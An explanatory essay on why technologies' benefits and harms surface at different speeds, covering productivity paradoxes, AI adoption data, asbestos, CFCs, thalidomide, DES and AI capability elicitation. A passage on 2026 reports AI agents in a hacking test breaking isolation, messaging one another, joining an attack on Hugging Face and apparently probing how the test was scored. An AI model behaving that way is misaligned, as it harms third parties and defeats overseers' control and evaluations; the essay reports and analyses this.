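David preferred the third explanation. Firms would need new equipment, skills and forms of organisation, and governments would need new rules. These changes typically take decades, and some of the investment would go into approaches that failed. He also described "technological presbyopia" (presbyopia is age-related long-sightedness), in which people see a technology's distant future clearly but overlook the obstacles just ahead. An engineer in 1900 could have made this mistake by picturing the electric factory correctly but expecting it within a few years.

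The figures soon fit David's view better. Labour productivity in US businesses outside farming grew by 2.43 percent a year between 1996 and 2001, up from 1.54 percent a year between 1991 and 1995. Much of the improvement came from computing and telecommunications.

Crafts questions whether there was ever much of a paradox, and suggests that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of computers. Between 1974 and 1990, these technologies contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. This was half of the total, and more than steam contributed to Britain's in any period, which was at most 0.38 points. Some of the difference comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality. Crafts roughly estimates that removing that adjustment would leave around 0.5 points, still more than steam's maximum.

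None of these figures measures how much slower growth would have been without the technology. If nobody had invented computers, firms would have spent some of the money on other equipment, which would also have raised output.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain how statistics can make a delay look worse than it is. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces goods worth $10 million a year. It then has ten employees spend a year redesigning how the firm works, and output drops to $9 million. The redesign is a valuable investment, but official statistics may not count it as one, so the firm's productivity seems to have fallen by 10 percent. Later, the same 100 employees produce $11.5 million a year. Productivity seems to have jumped by 28 percent from its low point, although part of this is the return on the earlier investment. On a graph, measured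 productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

Measured productivity growth across the economy is therefore too low while firms are making these investments and too high when the investments pay off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after correcting for this, US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official measure. The J-curve also makes disappointing data harder to interpret, because flat productivity could mean either that firms are preparing for large gains or that the technology isn't very useful. Telling these apart would require evidence that firms are reorganising.

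David and Wright argue that the history of electricity shows it was too early in the late 1990s to be disappointed with computers. They say it does not show that a productivity surge had to follow, or that computers would spread along the same curve as electric motors, because these outcomes depended on decisions that businesses and governments had not yet made.

### Will AI take decades?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint work, distinguishes several stages and ways to measure progress in each:

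- Methods are new techniques and the capabilities they produce, such as those of large language models. Researchers measure these with benchmarks.
- Applications are products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Researchers can measure their usefulness by comparing how well people work with and without them.
- Adoption begins when individuals try the products, which surveys can measure. It continues as organisations, laws and habits adapt to them, and only then would one expect a clear effect on economic statistics.

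Every stage takes time. An AI model may be able to do a task but not reliably enough for a product. A model that passes the bar exam isn't necessarily useful to lawyers, because their work is different from answering exam questions. People then have to learn how to use the product, and firms have to change how they operate. Narayanan argues that slow adoption will also slow the development of new methods, because AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn from practical experience. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason.

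Narayanan gives radiology as a cautionary example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, since it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. Radiology is now projected to grow for decades, and Narayanan says this does not seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at some identifiable skill. A possible explanation is that the job involves more than the tasks usually listed for it.

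In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe unpredictable effects on society as a hallmark of powerful technologies. They do not claim that AI's effects will be small or easy to predict.

There are several good objections to using electricity as a model for AI. The greatest obstacle to electrification was the old factory building, but a law firm can start using a chatbot without replacing its offices. AI does need new data centres, but AI and cloud companies pay for most of them, much as utilities paid for power stations. AI products also reach users immediately over devices they already own. And unlike electric motors, AI can help with its own adoption, by writing software that connects it to a company's records or teaching employees how to use it.

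These arguments are strongest for adoption by individuals and weaker for the later changes that Narayanan and Kapoor consider slowest, because AI cannot decide who is liable for a mistake or make a manager give up control of a department.

How long the benefits take also depends on how capable AI becomes. A system that could do an entire remote job might fit into a company as a new employee does, without much reorganisation. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI transforms the economy within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more human work to be supervising AI. But as the critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes, they say this division of labour does not apply to "superintelligent" AI, an idea they consider incoherent as people usually describe it. So part of the disagreement about adoption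 is about how capable AI will become.

### Adoption and productivity in 2025 and 2026

Individuals have taken up AI far faster than American households took up electric light. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, less than three years after its release. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals in the United States were using generative AI for work by November 2025.

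Most people who use generative AI do not use it for long. Narayanan cites estimates that 40 percent of adults used it, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of American working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percent, equivalent to saving a quarter of those hours.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census Bureau's surveys, reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026 and 25.0 percent by 1 November. If the share kept rising at its pace from mid-November to early October, half of US firms would be using AI towards the end of 2029.

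That would be much quicker than electrification, but the two measures differ. A firm counts as an AI user if it has used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks, so one employee with a chatbot may be enough. Electrification was measured by electricity's share of factory power, which reflects how heavily factories relied on it. But counting firms can also understate AI use, because it gives a corner shop the same weight as a large bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) finds that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

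Changes in the survey's wording make longer comparisons unreliable. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) traces how the question changed. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025. A chart published that month appeared to show large firms' use declining. The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions" instead, and the share for large firms was around 30 percent by February 2026 and 41 percent by October. A graph joining the two series would show a jump in adoption caused mostly by the new wording.

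The second change came in October 2026, after a presidential order renamed AI. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that this was formerly called AI. In the first results after the change, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that nobody has established whether the new name caused the shift.

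Firms' plans have been a good guide to AI adoption six months ahead. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that use at the end of June was in line with this. Firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected adoption to reach 22 percent within six months. From mid-May to late July 2026, adoption was between 20.6 and 21.8 percent. This record is short and covers a period of steady growth, so it is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be several years ahead.

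AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the share of firms using AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). It was nearing $70 billion by September 2026, but this figure is less certain because it comes from unnamed sources (Axios, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). The annualised revenue of its rival Anthropic had passed $65 billion by August 2026, according to a single source (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026).

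If both reports are correct, the two companies' combined revenue is equivalent to a little over 0.4 percent of US GDP, which is around $30 trillion a year. Income from steam engines was about 0.4 percent of Britain's national income between 1800 and 1830, when they contributed almost nothing to growth. The comparison is rough because the companies have many customers abroad and revenue is different from the income that capital earns. Steam's share did not reach 1.2 percent until 1850–1870. OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, more than tripled in a year, and if AI revenue kept growing at anything like that rate, it would soon be more than a small part of the economy.

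The evidence on productivity is more favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. Software should be one of the easiest industries for AI to change, because developers already work on computers and AI writes code well. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. Some of the extra code may have improved each release. But people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and find customers for it, and faster coding does less to speed up those steps.

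Other businesses also report using AI without rebuilding their operations around it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 2,473 business owners who had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme. The share using AI had risen from 56 percent in 2024 to 86 percent, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners are not typical of small businesses, as the much lower Census figures suggest. If AI is good at helping businesses adopt it, the gap between use and integration should narrow quickly over the next few years, which later surveys could test.

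For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. More than two thirds of all the executives surveyed used AI regularly themselves, though use averaged only an hour and a half a week.

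The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years and to reduce employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The executives' productivity forecast works out to nearly 0.5 percent a year, more than Crafts's estimate for steam at its peak but less than his estimate for computing and telecommunications between 1974 and 1990. The forecast is a clear break from their own recent experience, so it deserves some scepticism. If it proves right, AI's contribution to productivity will have reached nearly 0.5 percent a year about six years after the release of ChatGPT.

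## Why benefits and harms become visible at different speeds

Growth accounting leaves out many harms. It counts the insulation a factory buys but not the lung disease its workers develop decades later. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* argues that estimates of past productivity growth are too high wherever such side effects were large. A harm of this kind can exist for a long time before anyone sees it, and so can a benefit, such as aspirin's effect on heart attacks. How long this takes depends on five things:

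- Exposure: how many people the technology affects, and how heavily.
- Development time: how long the effect takes to appear after exposure.
- Distinctiveness: whether people can tell the effect apart from the results of other causes.
- Measurement: whether anyone keeps the records that would reveal it.
- Incentives: who gains by reporting the effect, and who gains by hiding it.

How quickly people notice a harm can depend more on how distinctive it is than on how large it is. Suppose 10,000 people take a new drug and it gives ten of them a disease. If the disease normally affects one person in a million, doctors would expect 0.01 cases in a group this size, so ten would stand out. If it normally affects one person in 20, they would expect about 500 cases, and the ten extra would go unnoticed because chance alone often moves that number by about 20 in either direction.

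Benefits often have an advantage on the last two points. Buyers usually notice whether they got what they paid for, and sellers advertise it. Many harms fall on people who did not choose the product, and it may be nobody's job to count them.

### Asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies whose first volume appeared in 2001, describes many harms that were detected slowly. One of the slowest was the harm from asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral fibre. Asbestos mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not decide to ban asbestos until 1998.

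Part of the delay was biological. Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos* that lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes asbestos dust. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, takes about 40 years on average, although a few months of exposure can cause it. British deaths from mesothelioma were therefore likely to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did.

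This long wait also meant that the evidence was always out of date. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry that factories were now taking considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling the dust, so the disease was less likely. Checking his claim would have taken decades, and by then factories had reduced the dust further, so people could make the same argument again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

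Smoking made it harder to identify asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. German authorities accepted in 1938, when lung cancer was still fairly rare, that asbestos could cause it. As more people smoked, lung cancer became common, and the British government did not compensate asbestos workers for it until the 1980s. Even then, workers qualified only if they also had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The two causes multiply each other's effects. Asbestos alone raised the risk about fivefold and smoking alone about tenfold, but together they raised it more than fiftyfold.

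The first health study of asbestos workers, published in Britain in 1930, found asbestosis in about a quarter of 363 workers and in 66 percent of those employed for 20 years or more. These figures were probably too low, because the study left out people who had already quit through illness. Gee encountered the same error when he visited asbestos plants as a trade union's safety adviser in the 1980s. Workers told him about the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, a group that did not include colleagues who had died.

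Companies had reasons not to investigate the harm closely. In 1953 Turner Brothers, a British asbestos manufacturer, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. He found that those with at least 20 years of exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and he published this in 1955 although the directors tried to suppress it. In the United States, Irving Selikoff could not get a company's records, so he used a trade union's. Of 392 workers with 20 or more years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis. Insurers had more reason to look for harm, since they would have to pay for it. In 1917 British factory inspectors judged the evidence insufficient for further action, but by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because of what they had seen.

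But ignorance explains only some of the delay. Britain introduced rules on factory dust in 1931 but had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. A study for the campaign group Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 people, compared with the 52,600 victims the government expected between 1969 and 2030.

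### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers began selling around 1930 for refrigerators and later put in spray cans. They do not burn and are hardly poisonous, so they seemed safer than the gases they replaced. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone.

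Doctors could hardly have discovered the harm from CFCs by examining their patients. CFCs exposed everyone on Earth to slightly more ultraviolet light, and the main result would have been additional cases of skin cancer, which was already common, so no patient could have traced a tumour to CFCs from spray cans. Molina and Rowland instead worked out the harm from chemistry before anyone had observed it.

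Confirmation of the theory depended on records kept for other reasons. British scientists had been measuring ozone from a station in Antarctica since the 1950s, and in 1985 they reported that a large part of it was disappearing each spring. Manufacturers had an interest in doubting the theory, but they also paid for some of the measurements through a panel formed by 19 companies, which eventually spent at least $20 million on research at universities and government laboratories, including work on the Antarctic ozone hole.

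Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and countries have since phased out almost 99 percent of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances. It helped that the companies that made CFCs could also sell the substitutes.

### Thalidomide and DES

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Its manufacturer, Chemie Grünenthal, advertised it as completely safe, and doctors in many countries prescribed it for morning sickness. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015), it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children. Two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently identified the cause in 1961. The drug left the market in Britain that November and in most other countries by the end of 1962.

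Detecting this harm took four years, even though nearly everything about it made it easy to see. It appeared within nine months of exposure, and many of the babies had missing or severely shortened limbs, a defect doctors otherwise almost never saw. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* recounts that McBride found it in the babies of one in five women who had used the drug in early pregnancy. Detection was slow because doctors had no system for reporting suspected side effects, so the pattern emerged from conversations and letters to journals, and because the company resisted the conclusion.

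The United States largely escaped the birth defects caused by thalidomide because a milder harm appeared earlier. Soon after the drug's release, some patients developed nerve damage. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the US Food and Drug Administration, was concerned about these reports and about possible effects in pregnancy. Despite pressure, she did not approve the drug.

The harm from another drug given to pregnant women, the synthetic hormone diethylstilboestrol (DES), was much harder to see. American doctors prescribed it from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. About 20 years later, some of the daughters exposed in the womb developed a rare vaginal cancer. It affected fewer than one in 1,000 of them, but in 1970 doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital reported seven cases in young women, an age group in which the hospital had no earlier cases. A year later they showed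 that the mothers of seven out of eight patients had taken DES, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer.

The discovery was partly luck. Two enthusiasts for DES had run early experiments at that hospital, so many local women had taken it. *The DES story*, by Ibarreta and Swan, suggests that the link might have gone unnoticed if the seven patients had been treated at different hospitals. Doctors would then probably never have found the much more common damage to the daughters' fertility, which takes a special examination to detect.

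A large trial in 1953 found that DES did not prevent miscarriage, yet doctors went on prescribing it for almost two decades. A doctor who gave a woman DES and later saw a healthy baby could not tell whether the baby would have been healthy without the drug. Benefits, like harms, can be hard to distinguish from the effects of other causes, and in this case the mistake made the drug look better than it was.

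| Case | First use | First warning | Main action | Years from first use to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1879 | 1898 | 1999 (British ban) | 120 |
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | 1987 (Montreal Protocol) | About 57 |
| DES in pregnancy | 1940s | 1938 (cancer in animals), 1970 (in daughters) | 1971 (US warning against use) | About 25 |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | Late 1950s (nerve damage), 1961 (birth defects) | 1961 (withdrawal) | 4 |

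### How often warnings are false alarms

These cases make a strong argument for listening to early warnings, but the European Environment Agency picked them with hindsight. Its *Introduction* says that the case studies concern well-known hazards whose effects people now understand. A collection of confirmed hazards leaves out the warnings that came to nothing, which is the reverse of the problem with Rosenberg's famous inventions. Maynard's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the first volume, points out that readers can't tell from that volume how often regulators get things right.

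The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary regulation, but considered none of the examples suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner later made a more systematic search for *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), collecting cases that critics had described as overreactions. Hansen and Tickner describe the results in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which appears in the agency's second volume.

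They counted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. A government had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. Of 88 alleged false alarms, four qualified:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return.
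- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs.

About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. For another third, the evidence was still uncertain. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, and cases where critics had considered only one of several risks.

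Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers used questionable criteria to label uncertain risks as real. For example, they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the study found so few false alarms.

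A simpler reason to distrust the figure of four is that the definition of a false alarm excludes every unresolved case. If all of the roughly 29 unresolved risks proved to be imaginary, the total would be about 33, even without accepting any of Cox's objections. Neither number is a rate of false alarms among all precautionary rules, because the 88 cases are ones that critics had complained about. The study shows that many popular examples of overreaction are poor ones, but it does not justify Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards.

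False alarms can also do harm. The swine flu campaign began after 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and experts knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccine and vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result. No epidemic came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of danger, but other officials thought distributing it would take too long if the epidemic arrived.

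### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people cannot foresee a technology's harmful effects early in its life, when it would be easy to change. By the time they can see those effects, so much of the economy has been built around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge had little hope of better prediction, although many people quote his dilemma as a reason to pursue it. He thought decision-makers should expect to be wrong and favour options whose errors would show up soon and cost little to correct. Other things being equal, several small power stations are better than a large one that takes ten years to build, because a planner who has overestimated demand can stop after building the second. This approach also requires somebody to keep looking for errors after the decision. Demos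 Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, proposes a similar approach called experimental governance, in which regulators and developers start working together early and repeatedly test and revise the rules.

History does not fit either half of the dilemma perfectly. Deane saw the danger of asbestos in 1898, when the industry was still small, and the problem was mainly that nobody followed up what she knew. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* separates such cases from those in which people could not have foreseen the harm. CFCs were in homes all over the world by the 1980s, yet governments still got rid of them. A technology may be much easier to replace than its prevalence suggests if someone can offer a good substitute.

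Collingridge's remedy has a more serious weakness when a harm develops slowly. A country can reverse its decision to allow asbestos, but this does nothing for people who have already breathed it in. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate, made years after asbestos imports had fallen steeply, of 250,000 future mesothelioma cases in the European Union. The decision looked correctable only because nobody could yet see the damage. Staying flexible can also be dangerous, since if swine flu had returned in 1976, storing the vaccine instead of giving it to people might have led to many deaths.

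An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that it is worth trying to anticipate harms when progress is fast, new discoveries can reach the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people have some means of influencing them. It holds that AI clearly meets most of these conditions, and that developers can change a model's design, whereas doctors cannot change a drug's side effects. The essay recommends considering only plausible extensions of existing systems, and asking which features would make particular harms more likely instead of trying to predict the overall outcome.

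The essay's main example of a successful warning concerns discrimination by machine-learning systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan. Researchers warned about it early, and the harm so far has been smaller than their work might have led people to fear. The essay credits the warnings. That may be right, but the warnings could also have been exaggerated. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence about what developers changed in response. The essay itself lists several predictions that proved too simple, including that AI-generated content would single-handedly destroy democratic institutions.

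### Can misuse come before benefits?

With asbestos, CFCs and leaded petrol, the benefits were obvious almost immediately and the harms took decades to emerge. Lead stopped engines from knocking as soon as a driver filled the tank. Some people expect the opposite order for AI, because misusing it doesn't require an institution's consent. A hospital has to test and buy an AI model, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before using it to read scans, but a fraudster can immediately use the same model to write convincing messages.

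Fraudsters can also tolerate more errors. A scam that works once in 1,000 attempts may be profitable if each attempt costs a fraction of a cent. A model that misreads one scan in 1,000 might still be too unreliable for the hospital, depending on how serious its mistakes are. A capability can therefore be good enough to misuse years before it is good enough for many valuable uses.

The older cases are consistent with this argument because they involve a different kind of harm. The harm from asbestos and CFCs was a side effect of ordinary use and built up gradually. Misuse is deliberate, and the person responsible usually wants results soon. A technology can produce both, so AI might bring fraud quickly and also have side effects that nobody recognises until much later.

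But many benefits don't need an institution's consent either. Hundreds of millions of people started using ChatGPT without asking an employer or a regulator. The slow benefits are mostly those that require organisations to change. Many kinds of misuse also need complementary innovations. A fraudster has to receive the money without being caught, and someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skills as well as instructions. Defenders can use the same models. The Bocconi essay predicts a continuing contest in which criminals find ways around each new safeguard, and there is no general rule about who benefits first in such contests.

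Early misuse can also take time to become visible. Victims of fraud may be too embarrassed to report it, and those who do report it rarely know whether AI wrote the message that deceived them. Users who benefit from a chatbot, however, are often happy to say so in surveys.

### How access to a capability spreads

How soon people can misuse a capability also depends on how soon they can get it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown start from the fact that training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper over time. Chips improve, and developers find algorithms that need less computation. This has two effects:

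- The access effect is that more people and organisations can afford to reach a given level of capability.
- The performance effect is that an organisation with a given budget can reach a higher level of capability.

Suppose a model with some new capability costs $100 million to train today. If the cost falls by a factor of f each year, it will be $100 million / f^t after t years. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, so we compare a threefold annual fall with a sixfold one.

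| Years from now | Cost if it falls threefold a year | Cost if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $0.5 million |

An organisation with $1 million to spend would have to wait about 4.2 years in the first case and 2.6 years in the second. Meanwhile, a leading developer with $100 million to spend two years from now could train a model that would cost $900 million today, or $3.6 billion with the sixfold fall. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and they are still ahead when others reach those capabilities.

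That gives society some time to prepare. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She thinks it is impractical to keep a capability out of most people's hands indefinitely, and that once leading developers have shown it exists, governments and companies should strengthen their defences before it becomes widely available. For example, if new models can find flaws in software, the makers of important software could use them to find and repair those flaws first.

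The buffer can be much shorter than the table suggests, because most people do not need to train a model themselves. If a developer releases an open-weight model with the capability, everyone else only has to pay for the computers to run it. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights. The decision to release a model's weights cannot be reversed, because the developer cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

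Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by timing how long an open-weight model takes to match a score that a closed model reached first. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put the average lag at about three months in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave a range of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Both figures date from late 2025. They describe general capability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks, could be longer or shorter.

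A few months may be enough to repair a known flaw in a web browser, but it is very little time for a hospital to replace old equipment or a legislature to pass a law. The lag is only part of the buffer, and it starts when a leading model acquires a capability. If nobody notices the capability for two months, there are two fewer months to prepare.

### Three effects of AI in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking abilities, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

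The attack became known quickly for much the same reasons as thalidomide's harms, though those reasons applied more strongly. It took effect at once, the organisation it affected could recognise an intrusion, and the agents' messages left a detailed record. OpenAI might have preferred to keep it quiet, but the victim had already made it public.

It took longer to learn what the agents had done. Late in August METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The harm was known within days, its source within about a week, and the agents'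 behaviour after six weeks.

The effect of AI on young workers is much harder to establish. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to compare American workers in occupations that AI could affect to different degrees. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. In their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), the gap was 19 percent.

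The records are good and cover many people, so the dispute is mostly about whether AI's effect can be separated from other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both changes could have hurt young programmers in particular. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out such causes by comparing workers within the same firm. This comparison accounts for anything that affects all of a firm's jobs equally, but not for a firm's decision to hire fewer junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI.

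*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) found no discernible disruption to the US labour market as a whole. There could still be a gap among the young, because workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. AI explains a widening gap better than the rise in interest rates does, because the influence of that rise should fade. But low hiring across the technology industry could also persist, so evidence that the gap is largest at the firms that use AI most would be more convincing.

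Nobody wants to wait for a biological attack to find out whether AI makes one easier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports an experiment designed to measure that risk in advance. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus.

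About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences weren't statistically significant either. Since only four or five people in each group finished the core tasks, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The experiment is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence about people who already had some training.

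By the time the results appeared, developers had released more capable models. Reassuring results about AI go out of date as models become more capable. With asbestos, by contrast, people could dismiss alarming results as out of date because factories were becoming less dusty. Researchers do not appear to have published a comparable laboratory trial of models from 2026.

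## How the abilities of a trained AI model are discovered

When a developer finishes training an AI model, nobody has a complete list of what it can do. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Many abilities help with that task, including grammar, arithmetic and writing software. Some of the abilities a model learns go unnoticed until somebody gives it an input that requires them.

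*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) was an early description of the difficulty of predicting a model's abilities. A model's average error in predicting text falls so regularly as developers add parameters, data and compute that they can calculate it in advance with a formula called a scaling law. But nobody could tell from the average error which tasks a model would be able to do, and some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, had appeared suddenly in larger models. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, because the average for a season is easier to predict than the weather on a single day.

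Ganguli and colleagues also argued that entire areas of competence could go unnoticed until someone happened to ask about them. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 (trained it further) for fantasy role-playing. Players discovered that the right inputs could get it to discuss any subject, so the game gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do. In their own experiment, the researchers found that language models could work as simple recommendation systems, although nobody had designed them for that.

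People sometimes miss an ability because they haven't prompted the model in the right way. In 2022, two years after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, Wei and colleagues published chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user adds a few examples of problems worked out step by step. Large language models then reasoned through new problems in the same way and answered many more of them correctly, without any further training. People who had judged such models by their answers to questions without these examples had underestimated them. Doctors similarly found new uses for beta-blockers by experimenting with drugs already on sale, but anyone can try a new prompt in minutes.

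### The steps of elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed what such work had achieved. A tester can take several steps, alone or together:

1. Change the prompt, for example by asking the model to reason before it answers.
2. Add solved examples. With examples, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters did better on a set of language tests than the full version, with 175 billion parameters, did without them.
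3. Provide tools. Researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator and a search engine, among other things, and it then beat GPT-3 on mathematical and factual questions. It also had a translation system, but its translations did not improve significantly.
4. Build a harness, so that the model can take an action, see the result and choose its next action.
5. Train the model further on the kind of task in question.
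6. Allow more computation per answer, either for longer reasoning or for many attempts, from which a program picks the best.

It is hard to say which step helps most, because ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a vocabulary test are different achievements. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique. The calculation goes as follows:

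1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the amount of training compute with which a model would reach the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting used results from two of Google's PaLM models, with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so training the larger one took about nine times as much compute. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised the smaller model's score more than switching to the larger model did. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore about 9. The technique required no training, but its longer answers took up to ten times as much computation.

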